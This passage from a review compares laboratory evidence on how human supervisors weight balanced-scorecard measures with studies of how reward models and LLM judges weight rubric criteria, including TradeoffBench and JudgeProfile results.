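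Aranda and colleagues' branch bonuses should be grouped with the dealerships, while Moers's and Bol's findings mainly concern ratings. The retailer's district managers did choose weights in one sense, because they based the rating on a checklist, including staff turnover, cleanliness, pricing and stock levels, and could give each item any importance they liked. But they sent head office only the overall rating, so nobody could estimate those weights from the company's records.

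Woods could see that a 3 had become a 4, and employees at the company Cai and colleagues studied could compare the published ranking with the final decision, but a changed weight leaves no comparable record.

This may be one reason there is so little evidence from other firms of the drift toward financial results seen at GFS. One hint of it comes from the interviews, where a supervisor at the professional services firm described colleagues with very poor behavior who had "been given strong ratings because their revenue is significantly better." Lillis and colleagues did not estimate how often this happened or whether it became more common over time. Several firms provide evidence that supervisors tend to be generous and sometimes correct for difficult conditions, but the evidence that open weights gradually turn a balanced scorecard into a financial one still comes mainly from GFS.

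## Laboratory experiments on how evaluators weight scorecard measures

Researchers who study pay records can't easily tell how much the profit figure influenced a rating, because supervisors also respond to things that nobody recorded. In a laboratory experiment, researchers invent a branch, its manager and its results, then randomly assign participants different versions of the scorecard and ask them to rate the manager. If the versions differ only in the customer score, and participants who see a high score give higher ratings by more than chance would produce, the customer score caused the difference.

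### Two clothing divisions

Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, ran the first laboratory experiment on how evaluators weight scorecard measures. They asked 58 MBA students to rate the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. RadWear sold casual clothes to teenagers, and WorkWear sold uniforms to businesses. The students read about each division's strategy and then saw its scorecard, which listed a target and an actual result for every measure.

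Each scorecard had 16 measures, four in each of the usual categories. Half were common measures, such as a customer satisfaction rating, which appeared on both scorecards. The other half were unique to one division. For example, only RadWear used ratings by mystery shoppers, because only RadWear had shops. The unique measures best reflected what each division was trying to do.

Lipe and Salterio independently varied whether RadWear or WorkWear did better on the common measures and which of the two did better on the unique ones. A division did better if it beat its own targets by more. Each student saw one of the four resulting versions and rated both managers from 0 ("reassign") to 100 ("excellent").

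Invented figures show how this design separates the two influences. Each cell gives RadWear's average rating minus WorkWear's.

| | Unique measures favor RadWear | Unique measures favor WorkWear |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures favor RadWear | +8 | +6 |
| Common measures favor WorkWear | −4 | −6 |

The average gap is +7 in the first row and −5 in the second, so switching the common measures from one division to the other changes the gap by 12 points. The column averages are +2 and 0, so switching the unique measures changes it by only 2.

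Evaluators' ratings followed the common measures, but the unique measures had no similar effect. Later researchers call this common-measures bias.

Evaluators seem to give unique measures less weight than common ones, but the evidence doesn't show that they ignore unique measures altogether. The experiment divided 58 students into four groups of only about 14 or 15, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found that evaluators used both kinds of measure.

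The bias is also easy to confuse with a preference for financial measures, but the experiment compared common measures with unique ones, not financial measures with nonfinancial ones. Taylor (2004), summarizing the experiment, concludes that people rely on "common, financial measures", although each category contained two common and two unique measures. Three-quarters of the common measures therefore concerned customers, internal processes or employees, and half the financial measures were unique.

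Some discounting of unique measures may be reasonable. If both divisions survey their customers, an evaluator can compare the two scores with each other and with their targets. If RadWear beats its mystery-shopper target by 10 percent, the evaluator has no matching WorkWear score to compare it with, and the target may have been easy. That justifies giving the measure less weight, but not disregarding it. Telling evaluators more about the measure might help, because they would have less reason to doubt it.

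Lipe and Salterio published a second experiment in 2002 on the layout of the scorecard. Some participants saw the measures grouped under the four category headings, and others saw the same measures in an ungrouped list. When several strong or weak results fell in one category, they moved ratings less under the headings than in the ungrouped list. The headings had no such effect when the strong or weak results were spread across the categories.

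One explanation is that people treat measures under one heading as partly repeating each other. A supervisor does learn less from four surveys of the same customers than from one measure each of customers, costs, training and profit. But the headings add no information about performance, so a firm that regroups its measures may change their implied weights unintentionally.

### Telling evaluators what the measures are for

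Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, compared measures linked to a business unit's strategy with measures that were not. They gave only some evaluators detailed information about the strategy. According to Bartlett (2012), in *The Effects of an Implementation Timeline, Strategy Buy-in, Experience, and Affect*, this information consisted of a written account and a strategy map, a diagram of how improving one measure should improve another.

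Without the detailed information, evaluators relied more on common measures than on strategically linked ones, and the linked measures had no more influence than the unlinked ones. When evaluators had the information, they relied most on the linked measures. This reversal is one of the largest changes any remedy has produced.

Lipe and Salterio's students had also read about each division's strategy, so a general description may not be enough. Evaluators may need to see how each measure fits into the strategy. For example, a firm might say it wants loyal customers but leave a supervisor to work out whether shorter queues or friendlier staff would do more to keep them.

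Bartlett describes a 2012 study by Hibbets and colleagues in which managers were more likely to use common measures if they thought a division's strategy did too little to set it apart from the market conditions that another division faced. This might be sensible, because it is fair to compare two divisions on the same measures if they do the same job.

An evaluator may know that better service leads to profit but not how long it takes. Bartlett cites a 2000 study of hotels by Banker and colleagues, in which financial performance improved about six months after customer satisfaction did. The hotels' managers knew that satisfaction mattered, but not when or by how much it would improve financial performance. A supervisor with the same gap in knowledge could blame a manager for low profits before the manager's work has had time to affect them.

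Bartlett tested whether a timeline would help evaluators weight scorecard measures. Evening MBA students played a divisional manager at an upscale retail chain, rated two store managers and divided a bonus between them. All the participants saw a strategy map, and some also saw a timeline of when each improvement should appear in the results. The timeline led only the experienced participants to concentrate on strategically linked measures that the store managers had had time to influence.

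The result for experience needs some caution because Bartlett measured experience in four ways, which made a chance finding more likely. Two of the measures gave significant results, years of full-time professional work and whether participants had themselves been evaluated on both financial and nonfinancial measures. Bartlett also asked whether participants believed in the strategy, because he thought a lack of commitment might explain why supervisors at GFS relied on financial results. Belief in the strategy had no effect on ratings or bonuses.

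### Training, feedback and having to explain

Training appears to reduce the bias without removing it. Dilla and Steinbart (2005) studied students who had learned to design balanced scorecards in a course. These students used both common and unique measures, but still gave the common ones more weight. Even well-trained supervisors could therefore give too little weight to the measures unique to each unit.

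Experience may help more when people can find out how well they are doing. Bartlett describes a 2011 experiment by Krumwiede and colleagues in which participants learned about outcomes over several periods. Those with more general experience of evaluation gave more weight to unique measures than those with less, and said afterwards that these measures were more relevant. Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, found that a different kind of feedback, which pointed out to evaluators that all the measures were important, could overcome the bias.

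Telling evaluators that every measure matters may simply show them what the researcher wants. They could then give the unique measures more weight to cooperate, without understanding them any better. Outcome feedback has less of this problem because evaluators have to work out which measures were useful. But Meyer's account of large firms suggests that real supervisors often get that feedback years late.

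Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The balanced scorecard*, considered whether evaluators might neglect unique measures because they put in too little effort or because they don't trust the data. To increase effort, they required some participants to justify how they reached their evaluations, which researchers call process accountability. To increase trust, they gave some participants a report from an independent party vouching for the relevance and reliability of the scorecard's measures. They found that either remedy, or the two together, increased the use of unique measures.

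I find the result for the independent report more revealing, because the report added nothing about how either division had performed but gave evaluators grounds for trusting the measures. If that changed their ratings, they had probably neglected some measures at least partly because they doubted unfamiliar data, rather than out of laziness. A firm could address that doubt by auditing its customer surveys as it audits its accounts.

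Accountability doesn't always help, and its effect may depend on what people have to account for. Dai, Kuang and Tang (2018), in *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*, cite a 2014 experiment in which holding supervisors accountable for the results of their evaluations made them use relevant and irrelevant information less well. A supervisor who will answer for the result may look for a rating that nobody will challenge, whereas having to explain the method gives a supervisor a reason to consider each measure.

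In most of these studies, a remedy is successful if people use the unique or strategically linked measures more. This standard makes sense in a laboratory, where the researcher has designed those measures to be informative, but a real firm may have chosen them by intuition, as Ittner and Larcker found most firms did. By the same standard, persuading Xerox's supervisors to give its customer satisfaction score more weight would have been a success, although the score turned out to have no connection with financial results.

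### Preferring a number from a database

Dai and colleagues could not tell from the GFS personnel records whether evaluators preferred objective measures for their objectivity or for something else those measures had in common, so they designed two experiments to isolate the preference for objectivity. They recruited working managers from a part-time business program at a Chinese university. The managers played a human resources director at a wholesaler of medicines and medical instruments and rated the heads of two distribution centers.

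In the first experiment, 71 managers saw five measures for each center. The two centers did equally well on punctual delivery. Two other measures, warehouse capacity use and equipment upkeep, were objective and came from company records. The last two, handling emergencies and developing employees, were subjective ratings by a regional vice president who supervised both centers. The head of one center beat the targets by an average of 10.3 percent on the objective measures and 4.9 percent on the subjective ones, and the other center's head did the reverse. The instructions said that the vice president's ratings had in the past been about as accurate and reliable as the company's records.

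The head with better objective results received an average rating of 82.5 out of 100, and the other received 80.8. The 1.73-point gap was statistically significant but small.

The gap does not reveal how much more the objective measures counted. Suppose each percentage point above target, averaged over the two objective measures, adds p points to the rating, and each percentage point on the subjective measures adds q points. One head is 5.4 percentage points ahead on the first pair and 5.4 behind on the second, so

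5.4 × (p − q) = 1.73, and p − q ≈ 0.32.

This fits p = 0.64 and q = 0.32, which would make the objective measures twice as important. It also fits p = 2.32 and q = 2, which would make them only 16 percent more important. To tell which pair is right, the researchers would have had to vary the two kinds of measure separately, as Lipe and Salterio did with common and unique measures.

Warehouse capacity is also a more specific idea than handling emergencies, so the participants might have preferred the clearer measure. The second experiment addressed this by varying the source of a single measure. All 40 participants saw one head who was better at innovation and another who was better at using warehouse capacity. The innovation score was the vice president's rating for about half of the participants and came from project records for the rest.

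The head who was better at innovation scored 1.79 points lower than the other when innovation was measured by the vice president's rating, but 1.90 points higher when the measure came from records. The two gaps differ by 3.69 points, but the evidence is weak because there were so few participants. If the source of the innovation score made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong in the predicted direction almost 7 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues then repeated the experiment using a growth rate for innovation in both groups, and again found a significant gap only when a superior had estimated the figure.

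Dai and colleagues attribute the preference to "lay scientism", a tendency to consider information from nonhuman sources more scientific whether or not it is more useful. They cite earlier research in which people chose between a stereo with more power, stated as a technical figure, and one with a richer sound, judged from experience. Most people chose the more powerful stereo, even though they expected to enjoy the other more.

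Responses from separate groups of managers make it less likely that the participants disliked the subjective measures for reasons other than their source. One group rated all the measures about equally important, with averages between 8.2 and 8.5 on an 11-point scale. Another considered human judgment an appropriate way to measure emergency handling and employee development.

But participants may not have believed what the instructions said about the vice president, and Dai and colleagues did not test whether they did. Most managers have probably met a boss who rated people unfairly, and a sentence in the instructions may not outweigh that experience. If so, the participants were following the statistical rule by giving less weight to a measure they thought was noisier. A firm would need a different remedy for each explanation. Evidence of a rater's accuracy would help with distrust, but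 might do little about a general belief that numbers from a database are more scientific.

### When one result colors another

In the experiments so far, evaluators received the subjective scores. Supervisors often have to produce those scores themselves after seeing the objective results, so the known results can spill over into the new ratings.

Dai and colleagues report that in a 2011 experiment by Bol and Smith, evaluators' subjective ratings of one task moved toward the objective result on an earlier, unrelated task, an effect called spillover. The evaluators also adjusted their ratings to make up for unfairness in the objective measure. These tendencies can work against each other. If a storm ruins a manager's sales, spillover makes the supervisor think less of how the manager trains staff, while sympathy about the storm may lead the supervisor to rate the training more generously.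 Fehrenbacher and colleagues found spillover again in 2018, but it was significantly weaker when evaluators thought more deliberately.

A spillover effect can be hard to see in a firm's records because it changes a score before anyone combines the scores. A supervisor could weight profit and staff development equally and apply those weights exactly. But if the profit figure had already raised the staff development score, profit would influence half the bonus directly and some of the other half indirectly.

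### Cutting a bonus for breaking the rules

Maske, Sohn and Hirsch (2021), in *How managerial accountability mitigates a halo effect in managers' ex-post bonus adjustments*, examined whether good results protect an employee who has done something wrong. Some companies let managers reduce a bonus after discovering misconduct. The employee's sales figures should not affect how serious managers consider the same offense.

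The first experiment used 160 business students in Germany, who received course credit. It had three steps:

1. Participants saw an employee's sales volume, market share and operating profit. The employee had either beaten the targets by 20 percent on average or missed them by 50 percent. Participants set a preliminary bonus.
2. They learned that the employee had broken the company's rules by engaging in nepotism.
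3. They set the final bonus, which could be up to 50 percent lower. Half of them also had to write a justification, which they believed would go to top management.

The second experiment used 270 employees from various industries, with an average of 22 years' work experience. A formula set the preliminary bonus at €10,000 for everyone, and the 50 percent limit was only a recommendation. The table gives the average cuts.

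| Participants | Justification required | Cut for high performer | Cut for low performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | No | 23.5% | 37.8% |
| Students | Yes | 37.7% | 41.3% |
| Employees | No | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Employees | Yes | 38.0% | 38.5% |

When evaluators did not have to justify their decisions, high performers lost about 14 percentage points less of their bonuses in both experiments. Requiring a justification reduced the difference to 3.6 points among students and 0.5 among employees, neither of which was statistically significant.

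The first experiment had a serious weakness. High performers started with larger bonuses, so they lost more in euros (about €3,400, an average cut of 23.5 percent) than low performers did (about €2,500, an average cut of 37.8 percent). The students might have had a fine of roughly €3,000 in mind for nepotism, which would take a smaller share of a large bonus than of a small one. The second experiment answers this objection by fixing the bonus at €10,000. High performers then lost about €2,400 and low performers about €3,850.

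Maske and colleagues think the employee's results changed how participants judged the employee's character. Participants who did not have to justify their decisions rated the high performer as more honest, compassionate and trustworthy, by 0.4 to 0.5 of a point on a five-point scale. Those who gave higher morality ratings also made smaller cuts. But participants answered these questions after setting the bonus, so those who had been lenient might have described the employee as decent to justify their leniency.

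A manager could also go easy on a high performer for a practical reason, such as the cost of finding a replacement. The effect of requiring a justification doesn't completely rule this out, because people might leave out such a reason when writing to top management. The experiments do show that the same offense led to different penalties, and that requiring a short written explanation removed most of the difference, almost entirely by making people harsher toward high performers. If the ordinary penalty was already too severe, the explanation would have made treatment more equal but no fairer.

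### How far the laboratory resembles a firm

Many of these experiments used students, but that is probably not their main weakness. Maske and colleagues got nearly the same results from students and from experienced employees, and Dai and colleagues used managers throughout. Experience matters more for the remedies. It determined who benefited from Bartlett's timeline and affected the results of the experiment by Krumwiede and colleagues, so a remedy that fails with students might still work with experienced supervisors.

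The evaluators also had little to gain or lose. The managers in Dai and colleagues' study stayed unpaid for about 20 minutes after a class. The employees in Maske and colleagues' study earned €0.50 for about 10 minutes' work, and the bonuses they set were imaginary. A supervisor with real money to allocate might read the scorecard more carefully. But that supervisor's own bonus might also depend on the branch's profit, which would make the bias toward profit worse.

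The employees were fictional, so participants had no friendships to protect and would not have to face the people they rated. Dai and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kramer and Maas in which earlier experience with a subordinate biased ratings. A real supervisor would also know things not on the scorecard, and could use them to correct for a misleading measure or to excuse a favorite.

Showing two managers side by side may exaggerate some effects because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it draws attention to the contrast between objective and subjective measures. Supervisors who rate one person at a time might notice the contrast less, although those who divide a bonus pool have to compare people.

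### Explaining what happened at GFS

The experiments give a good explanation for why supervisors at GFS did not favor the measures that best predicted profit. The evaluators Banker and colleagues studied couldn't tell strategically linked measures from unlinked ones until they received detailed information about the strategy. GFS's supervisors probably never had information that good about which measures led to profit.

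Lay scientism and distrust of human ratings could explain only part of GFS's preference for objective measures. Either should apply to any measure that depends on someone's opinion, but at GFS the preference appeared for financial and customer measures and not for strategy measures. The effect Dai and colleagues found also seems too small to explain how financial results came to dominate the bonuses.

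Spillover could have added to the influence of profit if supervisors saw the financial results before judging a manager's other work. Spillover seems more relevant to GFS than common-measures bias. Branches in the same business can share most of their measures, including the nonfinancial ones, so a preference for shared measures would not by itself lead supervisors to give profit more weight.

The experiments are much less useful for explaining why supervisors changed their criteria. Participants usually judged one set of results once, and the researchers inferred the weights by comparing groups, so the experiments can't show whether one person would use different weights next quarter. *Subjective Weighting Under Organisational Interdependence Conditions* comes closer, because its experiment examined supervisors' decisions about the weights themselves. It found that those decisions agreed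 with economic theory when parts of the organization depended little on each other, but not when they depended heavily on each other. The proposed explanation for the disagreement is that supervisors also considered fairness and how well the manager had performed. Weights that respond to performance would change whenever performance did. But GFS's bank branches depend relatively little on each other, so the experiment suggests that supervisors there would follow economic theory.

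The gradual shift toward financial results is equally hard to reproduce in a single session. An experiment would have the same evaluators rate the same managers over many rounds, with some evaluators paid according to their unit's profit and others paid a fixed amount. If only the first group gave profit more weight over time, the evaluators' own incentives would be a likely cause. If both groups did, fatigue or growing familiarity with the financial figures would be more plausible. A test for favoritism would also require evaluators who know and like some of the people they rate.

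## How reward models and model judges weight criteria

Experiments on supervisors tend to be small, partly because a person will read only so many scorecards in one sitting. Researchers can have an AI evaluator compare thousands of pairs of answers, each in both orders or on dozens of separate qualities, and so estimate its implied weights from far more judgments than a firm's bonus records usually contain. This is useful because the evaluator's developers often don't know those weights either.

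### How a reward model learns a trade-off

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person will prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people recorded. These people say only which answer they prefer, and nobody asks them how much accuracy or brevity matters.

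An invented example shows how their choices fix a trade-off anyway.

| How A differs from B | People who choose A | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| One more correct fact, same length | 88% | 2 |
| 100 words shorter, same facts | 73% | 1 |

If these effects are additive, one correct fact offsets the penalty for 200 extra words. An answer with an extra fact scores 1 point higher if it is 100 words longer and ties if it is 200 words longer. If it is 300 words longer, it scores lower, so a model trained on these scores would learn to leave the fact out.

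A reward model can learn a trade-off between criteria that no annotator would accept. Suppose half of the annotators always choose the more accurate answer and the other half always choose the shorter one. When they compare a long, accurate answer with a short, less accurate one, the votes split evenly, and the reward model learns to score the two equally.

A reward model's weighting also depends on which comparisons the developers collected. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. If the accurate answers in the training data are usually long, the reward model may give length some of the weight that belongs to accuracy. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that wordier answers tended to win in one public dataset, Nectar, and to lose in another, PPE Best-of-K. A reward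 model would therefore probably learn to favor length if trained on Nectar and to penalize it if trained on PPE Best-of-K.

A real reward model scores the text as a whole and doesn't score accuracy and brevity separately before adding them. The weight it gives accuracy relative to brevity may differ between a medical question and a request for a poem, and it contains no list of criterion weights that a developer could look up.

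### Adding up criteria or asking for one score

A developer who uses a model judge can at least write down the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues describe two ways to turn a rubric into a score. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including a label for each criterion's importance, and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This resembles subjective weighting with some guidance about what matters, while the first method resembles a formula plan.

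Gunjal and colleagues set the weights for explicit aggregation by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall. One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights total 5.3.

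One essential criterion is that the answer recommends a safe dose for the first four hours. An answer that meets every criterion except this one scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends the safe dose but omits the calculation steps, the patient's data and the optional comment scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. Gunjal and colleagues had instructed the model that wrote the medical rubrics to treat an answer as invalid if it missed an essential criterion, yet the formula gives the higher score to the answer without the safe dose.

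*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation, because an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It describes one alternative, which is to group several criteria and give credit only if the answer meets all of them. Kaplan had a similar doubt about adding up intangible assets.

Stated weights can also produce overall weights that nobody chose. In the medical dataset, essential criteria make up 31 percent of the criteria but about 42 percent of the total weight, calculated by multiplying the number of criteria of each type by that type's weight. The 42 percent depends on how many criteria of each type the rubric-writing model happened to produce.

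The way a program converts verdicts into numbers also affects the score, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats it as a separate choice from the weights. If a judge is 55 percent sure that one answer meets a criterion and 95 percent sure about another, a pass/fail rule gives both full credit. A program can use the probabilities instead, but when the judge is confident, they are so close to 0 or 1 that the result is nearly pass/fail.

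### Which method trained the better model

Gunjal and colleagues tested both methods by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a judge (GPT-4o mini) scored them, and training made the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

The single overall rating gave the strongest results. Compared with models trained by a judge that had no rubric, models trained this way scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They scored up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains reflect the benefit of using a rubric, not of leaving the weights open. Gunjal and colleagues plot the gap between the two rubric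 methods in a chart but don't state its size. They say fixed weighted sums offer more control but are sometimes brittle.

This is fairly weak evidence for open weights. The explicit method used only one set of hand-picked weights, and a better set might have won. GPT-4o mini also both supplied the training scores and graded the HealthBench answers, which could have favored whichever method best trained the model to get high scores from that judge.

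A further test suggests that the importance labels made little difference. A model trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2 percent on 1,000 HealthBench questions, and one trained without the importance labels scored 38.8 percent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent. The judge may have weighted the criteria itself, much as Rich found that managers apply their own weights when a scorecard has none. Or the criteria may have conflicted so rarely that most reasonable weights ranked the answers in the same order.

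In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum but changed how the judge scored each criterion. Training on ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models than training on true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with the stronger of two judges. True/false verdicts often gave several answers the same total, and in this kind of training a model learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. As with scorecard measures, a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight.

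Three larger models set the reference labels by majority vote. The stronger judge's ratings matched these labels less often than its true/false verdicts did, but the models trained on the ratings were mostly better. An improvement in the trained model therefore doesn't prove that the judge applied the criteria more accurately.

Explicit weights can still produce sensible rankings. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) graded research reports by 12 AI agents on 203 tasks. Annotators wrote 4,014 pass/fail criteria and gave each a weight between 0 and 1. The agents' ranking by weighted score correlated at 0.89 with a human ranking. This supports the method as a whole but is only weak evidence for the particular weights, because an agent that does better on nearly every criterion will rank higher under almost any weights.

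### Picking a winner when the rubric leaves it open

Researchers can tell whether a judge adds its own weights only from comparisons in which the weights decide the result. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes naming a winner only if every permitted set of weights produces the same one. Suppose the firm in the opening example lets each of the three weights range from 20 to 40 percent. Manager A could then beat manager B by 3 points or lose by 10, so the scorecard doesn't determine a winner. A supervisor who chooses one has added a premise, and Pan and colleagues want evaluators to declare it.

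The TradeoffBench test contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic. A program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer beats the other on at least one criterion.

Pan and colleagues told the judges which answer had won on each criterion, so the judges didn't have to read the answers. Under the rule they gave the judges, an answer won if it was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to reply that the winner was undetermined. The rule banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

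The researchers tested six open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) with step-by-step reasoning turned off or unavailable. All six were right on every pair without a conflict. The table shows how they judged the 1,345 conflicts, including when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

| Judge | Picked a winner | Picked the same answer after the swap | Picked the same position after the swap |
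|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% | 0% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0% | 0% |

Only the picks that stayed the same when the answers swapped places are good evidence of unstated weights. There were 577 of these, about a quarter of all the unsupported picks, and every one went to the answer that won on more criteria. Those judges acted as if the criteria had equal weights, which the instructions had forbidden. Most of the other picks depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B, for example, usually chose the answer in a particular position, so those picks don't show how it weights brevity or correctness.

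Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. In a further test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. The errors therefore seem to come mostly from failing to follow instructions, at least when the judge already has the scores.

Most rubrics contain no rule about conflicts, and reasoning can't supply one. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, the actual answers for 200 of the conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner in these 400 presentations. When the instructions left the trade-offs unspecified, it picked one in 176 presentations (44 percent) and stated its assumption in only 57 of those.

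The judge's own criterion scores showed a conflict every time, so it hadn't misread the answers as a clear win. This is the best evidence in the study that a strong judge fills in missing weights. However, the study changed the reply format along with the instructions, so it is uncertain how much of the difference came from the missing rule. A developer who needs a winner might also want the judge to choose. Even then, nobody could tell from the reply what had decided the choice in 119 of the 400 presentations.

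### Estimating the weights of 21 judges

Cao and colleagues estimated weights for a much wider range of qualities. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked 21 model judges which answer in each pair was better. In separate requests, they asked each judge which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and empathy. They asked each attribute question twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which took 182.7 million requests.

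They then looked for the weights that best predicted each judge's overall choices from its own attribute judgments:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))).

Each d records which answer the judge thought had more of an attribute, each w is that attribute's implied weight, and b allows for a general tendency to pick A. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with the weighted sum in place of the difference in scores. The approach resembles estimating a supervisor's weights from bonus data, except that Cao and colleagues could ask the judge about each attribute separately.

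The judges often compared attributes the same way but chose different winners. Among the 19 judges left after excluding two with severe position bias, pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. In one example, the judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. All 19 rated one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated the other more insightful.

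Agreement was lower than that average on some important questions. When the judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random answers. Cao and colleagues also counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which removed many uncertain cases. Some of the disagreement about winners must therefore come from disagreement about facts.

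The evidence that judges weight criteria differently is stronger. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights separately from two halves of the data, and the reliability of the estimates was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Random choices wouldn't produce the same weights twice, so noise can't explain why the average correlation of weights between judges was only 0.61. Differences in perception can't explain it either, because the correlation was 0.575 when the researchers used the same attribute judgments for every judge. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gave more to following instructions than to correctness.

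The estimated weights describe only the judges' behavior, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and the models may not combine attributes by adding them. The weights predicted about 82 percent of the judges' choices, so a fixed weighted sum fails to predict about 18 percent.

Cao and colleagues next tried two ways to make judges follow the preferences recorded in each dataset. In rubric prompting, they gave the judge the six attributes that best predicted those preferences. In reweighting, they kept the judge's attribute judgments and calculated the winner with weights fitted to part of the dataset. The table shows how often four judges then matched the recorded preferences on pairs the researchers had held back.

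| Judge | No change | Rubric with six attributes | Reweighting, same six attributes | Reweighting, all 87 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% |

Reweighting with all 87 attributes raised agreement for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5 percent to 72.0 percent. The judges had evidently detected useful differences but had not given them the same weight as the people or models that produced the labels.

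Naming the criteria in a rubric also helped, but its effect on the weights varied by judge. It moved the implied weights closer to the target on three of the four judges. On Qwen3.5-4B it moved them further away, even though the judge's choices improved. The rubric didn't include the target weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would follow them if they were stated.

### Verdicts that don't follow from the judge's own scores

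If a judge's weights are stable, even unusual ones, its overall verdicts should be predictable from its scores on the criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The study looked for the weights that best explained the verdicts. It also let a criterion's effect vary with its own score and the other scores, to account for a judge that, for example, counts style only when an answer is correct.

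| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) attributes the unexplained variation in verdicts to factors outside the rubric and calls it "implicit bias". Random changes in the verdicts would also leave variation unexplained, so this variation does not necessarily measure hidden weights.

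Feuer and colleagues told the judges to reflect on how much each criterion should count in the domain at hand, so a judge's weights could change from one request to the next. A judge that gave correctness most of the weight on a mathematics problem and style more weight on a poem would be following the instructions, but one set of weights for all 500 requests would fit its verdicts badly. A supervisor who changes criteria between quarters creates the same difficulty. Asking each judge to repeat its verdicts would show how much of the poor fit was noise, and estimating weights separately for each type of request would show how much was sensible adjustment.

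Conciseness is the study's clearest example of an ignored criterion. The judges scored it separately from the other qualities, but it had almost no influence on their overall verdicts. A developer who included it in the rubric to discourage long answers would have seen little effect.

Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into ratings like the Elo ratings used in chess. After this conversion, the criteria explained nearly all the variation, but Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides how inconsistent the individual verdicts are. Combining many verdicts reduces random error but not consistent bias, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the judge used the rubric.

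### Scoring criteria together or separately

Feuer and colleagues also found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. This could be spillover, where a good impression of an answer's correctness raises its scores for style and completeness. If so, weighting the criteria differently would have little effect, because they would all measure nearly the same impression. But good answers are often better in several ways at once, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that the judge confused the criteria.

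A developer can try to prevent spillover by asking the judge to score each criterion in a separate request. When Feuer and colleagues did this, the scores changed a lot but the models' ranking stayed the same, so the ranking was not a result of scoring the criteria together.

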